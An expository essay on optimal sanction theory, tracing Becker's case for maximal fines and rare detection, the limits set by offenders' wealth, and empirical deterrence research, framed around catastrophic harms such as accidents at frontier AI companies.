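# Fines before prison: optimal sanction theory and harms too large for any company to pay

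## How penalties deter and what they cost society

Optimal sanction theory is the branch of law and economics that studies which penalties a state should attach to harmful acts, how large they should be, and how much the state should spend on catching offenders. Its best-known result is that a state should raise an offender's fine to the limit of his wealth before sending him to prison, because a fine moves money from one person to another while prison uses up resources.

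That result leaves open what would deter a company that can cause more harm than it can ever pay for. A firm that owns $10 billion stands to lose the same $10 billion whether it does $20 billion of damage or $2 trillion. The problem is especially relevant to frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, if an accident with one of their systems could cost more than everything the company owns. Gary Becker, the Chicago economist who revived the theory in 1968, argued briefly in an essay later reprinted as Becker (1974), *Crime and Punishment*, that the state has to add prison or some other punishment to the fine when the harm exceeds what offenders own. Judging that answer requires understanding how a penalty changes an offender's decision and who ends up paying for it.

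The idea that punishment works by changing a calculation is much older than Becker. Cesare Beccaria, the eighteenth-century Italian writer on criminal law, held in *Of Crimes and Punishments* that a punishment achieves its purpose as long as the evil it brings, taking its certainty into account, exceeds the good expected from the crime. Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, turned this into numbered rules in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). The punishment must outweigh the profit of the offence, it must grow as it becomes less certain or more distant in time, and the legislator should prevent mischief "at as cheap a rate as possible". Bentham answered the objection that passion does not calculate by saying that "all men calculate", some less exactly than others, and that people who are after money calculate most of all. Economists then largely left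 the subject alone until Becker, according to Polinsky and Shavell's survey, *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2005). Becker called his own essay a resurrection and modernization of the two earlier writers. He added that the state chooses how much to spend on catching people as well as the size of the penalty.

### The offender's choice

Economists call a harm external when it falls on people other than the person who decides to cause it. A factory that empties its waste into a river saves the cost of carting it away, and the people downstream bear the damage. Becker treated crime as an activity of this kind. In his account, murder, tax evasion, price-fixing and speeding all bring somebody a gain and other people a loss. Polinsky and Shavell count as a gain the money a firm saves by not taking a precaution, such as buying pollution control equipment. For companies, such savings are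 probably more common than loot.

Becker's offender is an ordinary chooser. He commits the offence if he expects to do better from it than from spending his time and resources on something else, and what sets him apart from his law-abiding neighbour is the costs and benefits he faces, with no special criminal motive needed. Polinsky and Shavell (1984), in *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment*, boiled this down to one inequality. A person learns what he would gain from the act (their example is someone tempted to under-report his income, whose gain depends on his medical bills), and he goes ahead when

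g > p(f + ax).

An offender weighs his gain, *g*, against the expected sanction, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gives the simplest case, in which a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction amounts to an expected punishment of $100. Prison terms can be included by converting them into money. If a term lasts *x* years and each year is as bad for the offender as losing *a* dollars, the term is as bad as a fine of *ax* dollars.

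For example, suppose a factory owner can save $60,000 by dumping waste. He faces a one-in-four chance of conviction, which would bring a $100,000 fine and a year in prison, and he would pay $80,000 to avoid that year. His expected sanction is a quarter of $180,000, or $45,000. This is less than he would save, so he dumps the waste. If the prison term were doubled, and he would pay $160,000 to avoid it, his expected sanction would rise to a quarter of $260,000, or $65,000, and he would pay for proper disposal instead.

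The arithmetic assumes that the owner is risk neutral, meaning that he minds a one-in-four chance of losing $180,000 exactly as much as a certain loss of $45,000. Most people are not risk neutral about sums this large. Someone who dislikes risk would find the gamble worse than the certain loss, so a smaller penalty would deter him. The risk-neutral case is still the place to start because it isolates the effect of the penalties themselves.

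| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| H | Harm: the loss the act imposes on others, in money or a money equivalent |
| g | Gain: what the offender gets from the act, including precaution costs saved |
| p | Probability of sanction: the chance that someone who commits the act bears the penalty |
| q | Risk: the chance that a dangerous act leads to the harm at all |
| f | Fine |
| W | Wealth: the most that the state can collect from the offender |
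| x | Prison term, in years |
| a | Private cost: what a year in prison is worth to the offender, in money |
| b | Public cost: what a year in prison costs the state |
| c(p) | Enforcement cost: what the state spends to reach a given p |
| p(f + ax) | Expected sanction |

The two probabilities in the table, p and q, are easy to confuse. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, give the example of a firm that keeps toxic chemicals in a substandard tank. The chance that the tank leaks is q, and the chance that anyone makes the firm pay is p. When an act only risks harm, its gain is weighed against the expected harm, qH. The basic model assumes that the act always causes harm, and Polinsky and Shavell find that its main conclusions carry over to accidents fairly easily.

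The inequality applies to firms as well as people. A firm can pay the fine f, but only the people who run it can serve the prison term x.

### What society pays

Becker looked for the policy that minimizes the sum of three losses: the net damage from offences, the cost of apprehending and convicting offenders, and the cost of carrying out punishments. A state that cared only about deterrence could reduce offences almost at will by pushing the probability of conviction, p, close to one and setting the penalty above any gain. Once the costs of enforcement and punishment are counted, however, some offences are not worth the expense of preventing. Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, summarizes this by saying that there is an optimal amount of crime.

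Enforcement is the easiest of the three to understand. Stigler remarks that a state with enough policemen could identify almost every speeding car, but doesn't because the policemen would cost too much. Becker used a presidential commission's rough figures for the United States in 1965. Police, prosecution and courts cost about $3.2 billion, corrections about $1 billion, and private spending on guards, alarms and the like another $1.9 billion. The direct costs of crime were nearly $15 billion. That last figure is a poor measure of harm, as Becker partly concedes, because more than half of it was spending on illegal goods and services, mostly gambling, and murders were valued at the victims' lost earnings.

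A fine moves money from the offender to the public, but imprisonment leaves both worse off. Suppose a court fines the factory owner $100,000 and imprisons him for a year, which is equivalent to an $80,000 loss for him and costs the state $50,000. He is worse off by $180,000, while taxpayers gain $50,000 after paying for the prison. Society's net loss is $130,000, the sum of his loss from imprisonment and the state's expense. The fine doesn't add to that loss because other people receive what he pays, through lower taxes or more public services. In symbols, a fine of f costs society nothing, and a prison term of x years costs it (a + b)x, where a and b are the yearly costs to the prisoner and the state.

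In the chapter *Of the Properties to Be Given to a Lot of Punishment*, Bentham calls punishment "in itself an expense" and praises money penalties as the most frugal kind because the payer's pain produces some pleasure for the recipient. Becker later expressed this contrast as a ratio, the total social cost of a punishment divided by its cost to the offender. The ratio is about zero for fines. It is close to one for torture, which hurts the victim and costs the torturer little. It is well above one for imprisoning adults, because society loses what the inmate loses and also pays for guards, buildings and food.

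The private cost of imprisonment to the inmate, a, is easy to overlook because it appears in no budget. Becker's estimate of $1 billion in spending on corrections in 1965 excludes it. Becker defined this cost as the earnings an inmate forgoes plus the value the inmate places on lost freedom and consumption. It therefore varies from person to person, and the same sentence generally imposes a higher cost on a high earner than on a low earner.

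Fines are not literally costless. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge this in their 1984 paper but defend the assumption that they are as a simplification, because fines are much cheaper than prison. If an offender resists paying, someone has to find and seize their assets. Bentham had a different concern. He thought the pleasure of receiving money is usually smaller than the pain of losing it, though he allowed that the two might be equal when the payer is very rich and the recipient very poor. Neither point much weakens the contrast with prison. Bentham's concern matters less when the payer is a wealthy company, although the loss falls on its shareholders, who may not all be rich.

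Theft, like a fine, is a transfer, since the thief gains what the victim loses. Becker explained in a footnote why theft still harms society. Thieves use up time, effort and equipment and risk prison, and if theft is competitive, the value of what they put in roughly equals the value of what they steal. An involuntary payment can therefore cause a loss to society even though somebody receives it. The loss is the resources people use up in bringing the payment about, which for a fine usually means a modest amount of administration.

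### Whose gains count

Putting the pieces together gives the measure of social welfare that the model tries to maximize:

social welfare = (the sum of g − H over everyone who acts) − c(p) − p(a + b)x × (the number who act).

The fine does not appear in this formula. Polinsky and Shavell show why in their 1984 paper by writing out what an average citizen can expect. He pays taxes for police and prisons, and fine revenue lowers those taxes. He also faces an expected fine, which cancels out the tax reduction. The fine still matters a great deal because it helps determine who acts.

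The formula adds the offender's gain, g, as well as subtracting the harm. Suppose a firm's waste would do $1,000 of damage, and the state catches every polluter and fines each one $1,000. A firm that can cart the waste away for $700 will do so. A firm that would have to spend $1,300 will pollute and pay the fine, and on this measure society is $300 better off than if the firm had obeyed. When some polluters escape, firms weigh the expected sanction instead of the full fine. An expected sanction below the harm causes underdeterrence, meaning that some acts go ahead that do more damage than good, and one above the harm causes overdeterrence, meaning that some worthwhile acts do not happen.

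Many people find it strange to count a criminal's gain from a crime as a benefit to society. Stigler asked what evidence there is that society sets any value on the utility a person derives from murder, rape or arson. He also suspected that Becker included the gain for a technical reason. Raising a punishment seems to increase deterrence without using more resources, so without the offender's gain the theory would have put no limit on punishments.

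Miceli (2021) continues the dispute in *Should Offenders' Gains Be Counted?*. He thinks Becker had a deeper reason for counting those gains than Stigler suspected, which is that if crime is an external harm like pollution, it makes no sense to leave out one side's benefits. Lewin and Trumbull (1990) rejected the premise. They argued that criminal law condemns certain conduct as well as putting a price on harm, and that calling an act criminal already means judging that it has no social value. David Friedman (2000) replied that this assumes the answer, because if people are sorted into the deserving and the undeserving at the outset, any rule against the undeserving will look efficient. Miceli sides with counting the gains, and his best case is civil disobedience, where the lawbreaker's complaint is that the law favors the wrong party.

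In 1985 Shavell proposed a compromise that seems closer to how most people think. Society gives little weight to an offender's enjoyment of the victim's suffering, but more to a benefit such as reaching a destination on time. Under this distinction, a company's savings on precautions would count, because they are ordinary money that the company would have been glad to save without hurting anyone.

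The dispute matters less in practice than the intensity of the debate suggests. Polinsky and Shavell say in the 2005 survey that if a state refused to count the gains from some kind of act, it would want more deterrence of that act, possibly complete deterrence, and so a higher penalty and a higher chance of detection. The same framework would still apply. Both sides also agree that an act is never worthwhile if its harm exceeds any gain that anyone could get from it. That covers an act certain to cause a catastrophe, but it may not cover an act that carries only a small risk of one, because the company's gain is then compared with the expected harm, qH, and a large saving can exceed qH when q is small enough.

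## Becker's case for large fines and rare detection

A state can reach the same expected sanction in many ways, because a large penalty that few offenders suffer can deter as well as a small one that every offender suffers. In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, Becker (1992) traced his interest in this choice to a day when he was late for a student's oral examination at Columbia University. He compared the price of a parking lot with the size of a parking fine and his chance of getting one, and parked on the street. As he walked to the examination room, he realized that the city had probably made a similar calculation about drivers like him when it decided how often to inspect parked cars and how much to fine their owners. He began the examination by asking the student what drivers and the city should each do, a problem he had not yet worked out himself.

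### How Becker added up the losses

In the 1968 essay, Becker judged a policy by the loss it leaves society with:

L = D(O) + C(p, O) + bpfO.

The three terms are the losses from damage, enforcement and punishment described earlier. The formula is the measure of social welfare with its signs reversed, except that Becker let the cost of enforcement rise with the number of offences as well as with p. He also gives f and b different meanings from the ones used so far.

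| Becker's symbol | What it stands for | In the notation used here |
|---|---|---|
| O | Number of offences | The number who act |
| D(O) | Net damage from all offences | The sum of H − g over everyone who acts |
| C(p, O) | Cost of catching and convicting | c(p), if the cost depends on p alone |
| f | Any punishment, valued in money | f + ax |
| b | Social cost of a punishment per dollar it costs the offender | (a + b)x / (f + ax) |

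Becker's b is zero for a fine. For the factory owner's year in prison, it is $130,000 divided by $80,000, or about 1.6.

### From costless enforcement to rare detection

Becker's discussion of fines starts with a world in which catching offenders costs nothing. The second and third terms of the formula then vanish, and the loss is smallest when the last offence to go ahead brings its offender a gain equal to the harm it does. Offenders act as long as their gain exceeds the penalty, so the penalty determines what the last of them gains. The two conditions together require a penalty equal to the harm of the last offence. The state can catch everyone for free, so it sets p at one and the fine at

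f = H.

Becker used marginal harm in place of H in this formula because he allowed each further offence to do more damage than the one before. If the harm exceeds anything an offender could gain, the same fine deters every offence.

He next added enforcement costs, still assuming that the state catches every offender. The fine then has to equal the harm plus the cost of dealing with one more offender. If an act does $10 million of harm and each case costs $1 million to investigate and prosecute, the fine should be $11 million. A firm that would gain $10.5 million from the act ought to be deterred, because its gain is less than the combined cost of the harm and the case. Polinsky and Shavell (1992), in *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines*, later separated costs that grow with the number of offenders, which raise the optimal fine, from costs that do not, which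 have no direct effect on it. The fine would therefore include a regulator's prosecution costs but not the rent on its headquarters.

Becker's best-known conclusion is that, if the state can also choose p, the chance of conviction, it should lower p "arbitrarily close to zero" while raising the penalty enough to keep the number of offences at its best level. Suppose the state halves p and doubles the penalty. Risk-neutral offenders face the same expected sanction, so the same people offend and do the same damage. The cost of punishment also stays the same, because half as many people each bear twice as much. But enforcement costs less, and the state can repeat the step.

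Becker thought this saving might explain why Britain and other English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined severe punishments with a low chance of conviction. Police and judges are a visible expense, and cutting them while punishing more harshly has no equally obvious drawback, so governments face steady political pressure to do it.

The argument depends on how offenders feel about risk. Becker held that it applies even more strongly to people who dislike risk, because halving the chance of conviction and doubling the penalty deters them more. He left out the burden of bearing that risk, which is one reason later writers favored smaller fines. People who enjoy risk mind a one-in-five chance of losing $50 million less than the certain loss of $10 million. For them, lowering the chance of conviction and raising the penalty to match leads to more offences,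 so the best policy keeps both at moderate levels. Becker cited estimates by Smigel and Ehrlich for seven American felonies, in which the chance of conviction usually affected offending more than the severity of punishment did, as it would if offenders enjoyed risk. The felonies included murder, burglary and car theft, so the estimates are weak evidence about how firms respond to fines.

### A worked example with a limit on wealth

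A state cannot raise fines without limit, because offenders can pay only what they have. In a hypothetical industry, 100 firms can each save money by skipping a precaution, and each firm that skips it does $10 million of harm. The savings are spread evenly across the firms, from zero to $20 million. Each firm owns $50 million, and the regulator must spend $2.5 million for every percentage point of p, the probability of detection.

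| Fine | p | Expected fine | Firms that act | Their gains minus the harm | Enforcement cost | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | 1 | $10m | 50 | $250m | $250m | $0 |
| $20m | 0.5 | $10m | 50 | $250m | $125m | $125m |
| $50m | 0.2 | $10m | 50 | $250m | $50m | $200m |
| $50m | 0.18 | $9m | 55 | $247.5m | $45m | $202.5m |

The first three policies produce the same behavior. Firms that would save less than $10 million by skipping the precaution take it, and the other fifty skip it. With certain detection, enforcement costs as much as deterrence gains, so society does no better than it would with no regulator and all 100 firms skipping the precaution. A $20 million fine halves the enforcement cost, and a $50 million fine cuts it to a fifth. A $50 million fine equals the firms' wealth, so the regulator cannot lower p any further without weakening deterrence.

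Polinsky and Shavell showed in 1984 that the regulator should lower p slightly further anyway. When the expected fine is exactly $10 million, the deterred firms closest to acting would gain almost as much as the harm they would do. Letting them act therefore adds very little net harm (harm minus the firms' gains), while the enforcement savings are substantial from the start. Reducing p from 0.20 to 0.19 saves $2.5 million and adds about $0.6 million of net harm. Reducing it to 0.18 saves another $2.5 million and adds about $1.9 million of net harm. A further reduction to 0.17 would add $3.1 million, which is more than it saves, so the regulator should stop at 0.18.

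The optimum therefore leaves some underdeterrence. Five more firms act than would if the expected fine equalled the harm, and each of them gains less than the $10 million of damage it does. In symbols, the best p satisfies

(H − pW) × (the number of acts that a small rise in p prevents) = the cost of that rise.

The right-hand side is positive, so the expected fine, pW, must be less than H. Becker came close to this result in 1968, when he found that if the fine is fixed and the state can adjust only p, it should usually tolerate more offences than it would if enforcement were free. A limit on wealth fixes the fine in this way.

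Polinsky and Shavell note two exceptions. One arises when the harm exceeds the most any offender could gain. If none of the firms could save more than $6 million, a p of 0.12 would make the expected fine $6 million and deter them all. With these numbers, complete deterrence would be worth the expense. The expected fine would be well below the harm, but to deter every firm it only has to match the largest gain.

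The other exception arises when each act also costs the state money. Suppose the regulator has to spend $2 million investigating every incident, whether or not it finds the firm responsible. More incidents now mean more investigations, so the best p rises to 0.22. The expected fine is then $11 million, more than the harm. Friedman (1981), in *Reflections on Optimal Punishment*, gave a general rule that covers both outcomes. The expected punishment should equal the net cost to society of relaxing punishment just enough to cause one more crime. In the original example, one more act does $10 million of harm, but the lower p that causes it saves $1 million on detection, so the net cost is $9 million. Adding a $2 million investigation raises the net cost to $11 million.

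### Why Becker preferred fines

Becker thought states should use fines whenever offenders can pay them. His first reason was that fines, unlike prison, do not use up resources. He quoted the legal historians Pollock and Maitland, who wrote that people in early England would have thought prison useless because it did not satisfy revenge, kept the criminal idle and cost money.

He also argued that fines compensate victims, while prison makes them pay a second time through taxes. He suggested this explains some of the hostility toward former prisoners, who have not paid their debt to society and who face legal and social restrictions after release. Nobody campaigns to rehabilitate people who have paid a fine. But Becker used "victims" to mean the rest of society, not only the people an offence hurts. When p is 0.2, the regulator in the example collects $500 million from ten firms, which equals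 the harm done by all fifty. The people harmed by the other forty firms receive money only if the state passes it on. When p is 0.18, the fines bring in about $495 million against $550 million of harm, so even society as a whole is not fully compensated.

A third reason to prefer fines is that the state needs to know less to set them. Suppose it lengthens a prison term by 10 percent. If offences fall by 5 percent, prisoners serve more years in total and the cost of punishment rises. If offences fall by 20 percent, both fall. A state that relies on prison therefore has to know how strongly offenders respond to punishment, and Becker pointed to the long fight over the death penalty as evidence of how hard that is to learn. A fine equal to the harm plus the cost of catching the offender requires no such knowledge. He thought this might be why economists who write about pollution almost never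 mention motive or intent, whereas criminal lawyers always do, since premeditation, sanity and age are rough guides to how a person will respond to punishment.

This advantage is limited because the state needs to know how offenders would respond in order to choose p, even though it can ignore their responses when setting the fine for a given p. The regulator in the example chose a p of 0.18 because it knew how many firms stood to save between $9 million and $10 million. Becker acknowledged in a footnote that responses still matter for choosing p. Rare detection, the part of his argument that saves the most money, therefore requires the information he said the state didn't need to set fines.

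Becker gives another reason in the reprinted essay's discussion of antitrust law. Most economists of his time thought restraints of trade such as price-fixing harmed the public more than they benefited the firms, but Joseph Schumpeter and other critics thought some restraints raised economic welfare. Becker argued that a court need not decide who is right. If it charges firms for the harm their restraints cause, they will drop those that do more harm than good and pay to keep the others. He conceded that courts would make serious mistakes in estimating the harm, but replied that they already put a price on personal injuries and probably do so reasonably well.

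A common objection to this approach is that it lets people pay to commit crimes. Becker answered that every punishment is a price, and that six months in jail can be the price of stealing a car. If fully applied, his argument would turn much of criminal law into a branch of tort law, the part of civil law that makes people pay for the injuries they cause. Courts would assess the harm and collect that amount from the offender, and an act would be a crime only if the offender could not pay.

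### Does the fine depend on harm or on wealth?

Becker rejected Bentham's view that a fine should take the same share of every offender's fortune. He wrote that, to minimize society's losses, fines should depend on the total harm that offenders do, "and not directly on their income, race, sex, etc." Yet Polinsky and Shavell credit him with the first proof that the optimal fine for a risk-neutral offender equals the offender's wealth. If a firm with $50 million and a firm with $500 million do the same harm, a fine that depends only on harm should be the same for both, but a fine equal to wealth should be ten times larger for the second.

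The two claims apply to different cases. Becker's remark about income refers to his formula for a state that catches everyone, where the fine equals the harm plus the cost of catching the offender. When the state also chooses p, the harm determines roughly how large the expected fine should be, and wealth determines which combination of fine and p the state should use. To produce an expected fine of about $10 million, the regulator would combine a $50 million fine with a p of about 0.2 if every firm owned $50 million, or a $500 million fine with a p of about 0.02 if every firm owned $500 million. Becker also didn't quite argue for a fine equal to wealth, because he put no ceiling on the penalty when he argued for a p near zero. That result comes from combining his argument with a limit on what offenders can pay.

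A more realistic regulator would face rich and poor firms together and catch both at the same rate, because detection that distinguishes firms by wealth would be hard to design. Polinsky and Shavell analyzed this case in their 1984 paper. Suppose p is 0.18 for everyone. A firm with $50 million should lose all of it, but its expected fine is only $9 million. A firm with $500 million or $5 billion should pay about $55.6 million, which makes its expected fine $10 million. A larger fine would overdeter it. Becker's statement that the fine depends on harm is therefore true of firms that can afford the right fine, while other firms should pay all their wealth.

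The same reasoning limits how rare detection can be. Since the fine cannot exceed W, p must be at least H/W for the expected fine to match the harm. For firms that own $50 million, a harm of $10 million requires a p of 0.2, a harm of $25 million requires 0.5, and a harm of $50 million requires the regulator to catch every offender. If the harm is $100 million, even certain detection gives an expected fine of only half the harm. Becker's savings from rare detection are therefore available only when the harm is small compared with what the offender owns.

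## Why real penalties stay below the offender's whole wealth

Becker's argument implies extreme fines even for trivial harms. Jolls (2004), in *On Law Enforcement with Boundedly Rational Actors*, quotes a textbook example by Polinsky in which every double-parked car causes $10 of congestion. The city's cheapest enforcement option is a part-time inspector who costs $500 a year and catches one violator in a thousand. By Becker's argument, the city should hire him and fine each driver he catches $10,000. No real city does this. Some of the reasons economists have offered depend on the harm being small, so they hardly apply to a company that could cause a catastrophe.

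### A small chance of ruin

Most drivers would rather lose $10 for certain than run a one-in-a-thousand risk of losing $10,000. Polinsky and Shavell (1979) showed in *The Optimal Tradeoff Between the Probability and Magnitude of Fines* that this aversion to risk can be enough to make the best fine smaller than the offender's wealth.

Suppose a builder who owns $100,000 is tempted to dump rubble in a field, which does $1,000 of harm. To measure his dislike of risk, we use the common textbook assumption that losing half his wealth is equally bad for him however much he has. This assumption makes losing everything infinitely bad, so the harsher fine below leaves him a tenth of his wealth.

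| Fine | Chance of paying it | What the builder would pay to escape the gamble | What the state collects on average | Loss that benefits nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 10% | $1,048 | $1,000 | $48 |
| $90,000 | 0.458% | $1,048 | $412 | $636 |

The two policies deter the builder equally, but under the harsher one he bears a burden equivalent to losing $1,048, while the public receives only $412 on average. The difference is a real loss, like the burden a prison term places on the prisoner. The harsher policy is better only if it saves more than $588 in detection costs for each builder who dumps anyway.

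Risk aversion explains less of this gap than it first seems to. Kaplow (1989), in *The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, observed that many real fines are so low that raising them slightly would add only trivial risk. Doubling a $50 parking ticket, for example, would hardly expose anyone to ruin. In one of his numerical examples, everyone's wealth is twelve times the harm from a single act, and stopping every offender would cost nearly as much as all the harm they could do. The state therefore deters only the people with little to gain. The others still offend and bear the risk of being fined, so the best fine is below the maximum, but only by about a sixth.

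Risk aversion is also a weaker reason to keep fines below the offender's whole wealth when the offender is a large company, because shareholders who own stock in many companies lose little when one fails. Managers are less protected, since their jobs and reputations depend on a single firm.

### One chance of detection for everybody

The regulator described earlier caught rich and poor firms at the same rate, so it had to fine the rich ones less than everything they owned. Polinsky and Shavell (1991), in *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals*, showed that the best fine in such a case may be less than most people's wealth.

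Suppose an offence does $1,000 of harm, and four in five potential offenders own $100,000 while the rest own $5,000. If everyone owned $100,000, the state could catch 1 percent of offenders and take everything they had. But at that rate the poorer group would face an expected fine of only $50. If the state raises the probability to 10 percent to deter more of them, the richer group should pay only $10,000, a tenth of what they own, because their expected fine then equals the harm.

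This reasoning assumes that some offenders' gains exceed the harm they cause. If none do, an excessive fine on the rich deters no act worth allowing, so the state has no reason to lower it as long as offenders are risk neutral and courts make no mistakes.

When one patrol or audit can detect many kinds of offence, the best fine rises with the harm and takes the offender's whole wealth only for the most harmful acts. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a roadside police officer who watches for littering, speeding and running red lights. Suppose the officer catches 5 percent of each offence. If littering does $20 of harm, the fine for it should be $400. If running a red light does $5,000 of harm on average, the fine should be $100,000, which many drivers could not pay. The state could save money by cutting patrols and raising the fine for littering, but this would weaken deterrence against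 running red lights, because the fine for that is already as high as it can go.

### An offender with nothing left to lose

Stigler proposed that the need to deter worse crimes limits the punishment for lesser ones, and doubted that the offender's gain sets the limit. People choose which crime to commit as well as whether to commit one. If the state executes people for both minor assault and murder, the penalty gives someone who has committed an assault no reason to stop there. If it cuts off a thief's hand for taking $5, he may as well take $5,000. Stigler called the effect of the extra penalty for the worse crime "marginal deterrence."

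An expected sanction equal to the harm automatically gives offenders a reason to do less harm. In an example from Polinsky and Shavell, each gallon of waste that a polluter dumps into a lake does $100 of damage, so his expected fine rises from $100 for one gallon to $500 for five. If the chance of detection is one in ten, the fines themselves are $1,000 and $5,000. If the polluter would instead lose all his wealth for dumping any amount, then once he had decided to dump one gallon, he would save nothing on fines by holding back the other four.

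The state can also make the worse offence riskier by investigating it harder. Polinsky and Shavell suggest that police could spend more on finding kidnappers who kill their victims than on finding those who do not. Stigler expected states to pursue larger crimes more tenaciously as well as punish them more heavily. This approach does not help when a single patrol or audit detects both offences at the same rate.

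Marginal deterrence also has a drawback. To leave room for heavier penalties for serious offences, a state may have to make the penalties for minor ones so light that more people offend in the first place. Marginal deterrence deserves more weight when people who commit the smaller offence often have a chance to go on to the larger one. A double-parked driver rarely has that chance, but a company that has hidden one safety failure may well have to decide whether to hide the next.

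### Juries that refuse to convict

Becker let the state choose the probability of conviction and the penalty separately, but juries may convict less often when they think a penalty is too harsh. A harsher penalty can then reduce the expected sanction. Suppose juries convict half of the guilty defendants who face a $10,000 fine but only 4 percent of those who face a $100,000 fine. Raising the fine from $10,000 to $100,000 would lower a guilty defendant's expected fine from $5,000 to $4,000.

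In *How Punishment Severity Affects Jury Verdicts*, Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2018) studied this effect in the records of the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, from 1772 to 1871. Parliament abolished the death penalty for different offences at different times, so they could compare the change in verdicts after abolition with the change for other offences over the same period. They also examined verdicts before and after the American Revolution, which temporarily stopped Britain from transporting convicts overseas. Juries became more willing to convict once the penalty was milder, and the effect was large and permanent.

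Hjalmarsson told the American Economic Association that police, prosecutors and judges, like jurors, may be less willing to carry out a punishment they consider too harsh. She thinks a death penalty for drug trafficking might fail to deter for this reason.

A legislature could respond by moving the power to fine from juries to a regulator, but an official would still have to decide whether to bring the case. It is also unclear how far the Old Bailey results apply to fines. A juror who would not send a thief to the gallows might be willing to bankrupt a company. Officials might hesitate more, because the company's workers and customers would suffer too.

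### Paying for the offenders who escaped

Many people would call a $10,000 parking fine unfair even if it deterred the right number of drivers. *The Fairness of Sanctions* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2000) adds this reaction to the standard model by assuming that the public's well-being depends on how closely the penalty matches what people think the act deserves.

In one example, an offence does $1,000 of harm, the public thinks $1,500 is the fairest fine, and each offender has $10,000. The chance of detection is 15 percent. If deterrence were the only goal, the best fine would be $1,000 / 0.15, or about $6,667. Taking fairness into account lowers it to $3,946, because a higher fine would deter more people but would be more unfair to those who still offended.

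At the best fine in this example, each offence adds offended public feelings valued at about $281 to the $1,000 of harm. About $191 of the $281 comes from the 85 percent chance that the offender pays nothing, and the other $90 from the chance that he pays too much. People in this example would therefore like offenders to pay less and to escape less often.

Polinsky and Shavell find that concern for fairness could raise or lower the best probability of catching violators. If the public will not accept a parking fine above $100, the city must catch at least 10 percent of violators to produce an expected fine of $10. But each extra violator caught adds less deterrence than it would with a larger fine, so the city may decide that catching more of them is not worth the money.

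Polinsky and Shavell's model includes fairness as a public preference, which they defend as the only way to include it. Someone who believes that punishment should be proportionate for its own sake would disagree. If the public enjoyed seeing drivers ruined, that enjoyment would count in favor of larger fines in the model, but this person would give it no weight.

The model also leaves out the unequal treatment of people who committed the same offence. When the inspector catches one driver in a thousand, that driver pays for roughly a thousand offences and the other 999 pay nothing. A defender of rare detection can answer that all of them faced the same odds and could have parked legally. That answer is more convincing for a company with lawyers to estimate the odds than for a driver who has never thought about them.

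### Certainty and severity in practice

Becker's trade of certainty for severity also assumes that risk-neutral offenders respond only to the expected sanction. Jolls gives reasons to doubt this, since people tend to think bad things are less likely to happen to them than to others. In one study she cites, drivers who drank alcohol thought they were less likely than the average driver to be caught driving over the alcohol limit. Even those who said they never did so thought this. If drivers in Polinsky's city believe their chance of a fine is one in two thousand, the $10,000 fine deters them only as much as an accurately perceived $5,000 fine would.

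The city could offset optimism by raising the fine further, so optimism alone is no reason to favor certainty over severity. Prospect theory, which Jolls describes, does provide a reason. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed it from experiments, and it holds that the difference between losing $100 and losing $200 matters more to people than the difference between losing $1,100 and losing $1,200. To an offender who thinks this way, a tenfold fine is less than ten times as bad, so rare, extreme fines would deter too little, as they would for Becker's offenders who enjoy risk.

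Studies of actual crime mostly find that the certainty of being caught deters more effectively than the severity of the punishment. Nagin (2013), in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, reached this conclusion after reviewing the evidence. Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, found considerable evidence that crime responds to policing, but far less that it responds to harsher sentences.

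Cities often hire police because crime is rising, so simply comparing police numbers with crime rates can make police look useless or harmful. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2004), in *Do Police Reduce Crime?*, avoided this problem by studying Buenos Aires after a 1994 terrorist attack on a Jewish center. The government posted guards outside Jewish and Muslim institutions regardless of local crime, and car theft fell by about 75 percent on the guarded blocks but not one or two blocks away. Weisburd (2021), in *Police Presence, Rapid Response Rates, and Crime Prevention*, tracked patrol cars in Dallas and estimated that a 10 percent drop in police presence at a location raised crime there by about 7 percent.

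Longer sentences have had smaller or more expensive effects. Lee and McCrary (2017), in *The Deterrence Effect of Prison*, found that offending fell by only about 2 percent when young offenders in Florida turned eighteen and became subject to much harsher adult penalties. Helland and Tabarrok (2007), in *Does Three Strikes Deter?*, found a larger response to California's law imposing 25 years to life for a third serious conviction, though still a modest one for such a severe penalty. The law reduced felony arrests by 17 to 20 percent among people with two qualifying convictions, compared with people who had stood trial for two such offences but had only one qualifying conviction.

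These results are weaker evidence against large fines than they seem. Nagin points out that the evidence for certainty comes mainly from police whose presence discourages crime on the spot. Police who can stop a theft do more than raise the chance of a later conviction. The sentencing studies also concern years in prison far in the future, which impatient young offenders may barely consider. A company has to pay a fine much sooner, and its managers are probably more patient than those offenders.

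Evidence suggests that companies do respond to enforcement. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) found that injuries fell by 9.4 percent at workplaces California's safety regulator had picked at random for inspection, relative to similar workplaces it had not inspected. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that one more fine on an American pulp or paper mill reduced violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) estimated that a single press release about a workplace's safety violations improved compliance at other workplaces as much as 210 inspections would have.

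The last two results show that firms learn from what happens to other firms, so a regulator can influence companies it has not visited. But none of these studies included a fine that threatened a firm's existence. Price-fixing cartels, which face much larger fines, come closer. The research therefore supports frequent and visible enforcement, but it doesn't show how companies would respond to a small chance of losing everything.

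### When the harm is a catastrophe

Most of these reasons are weaker when the harm exceeds anything the offender owns. Suppose one company owns $10 billion, another owns $500 billion, and either could do $2 trillion of damage. Taking everything from both would still leave their expected fines below the harm, so unequal wealth gives the state no reason to stop short of the maximal fine. The evidence on certainty also no longer helps the state choose between catching more offenders and fining them more heavily, because it needs both the highest fine and the highest probability of catching offenders that it can get.

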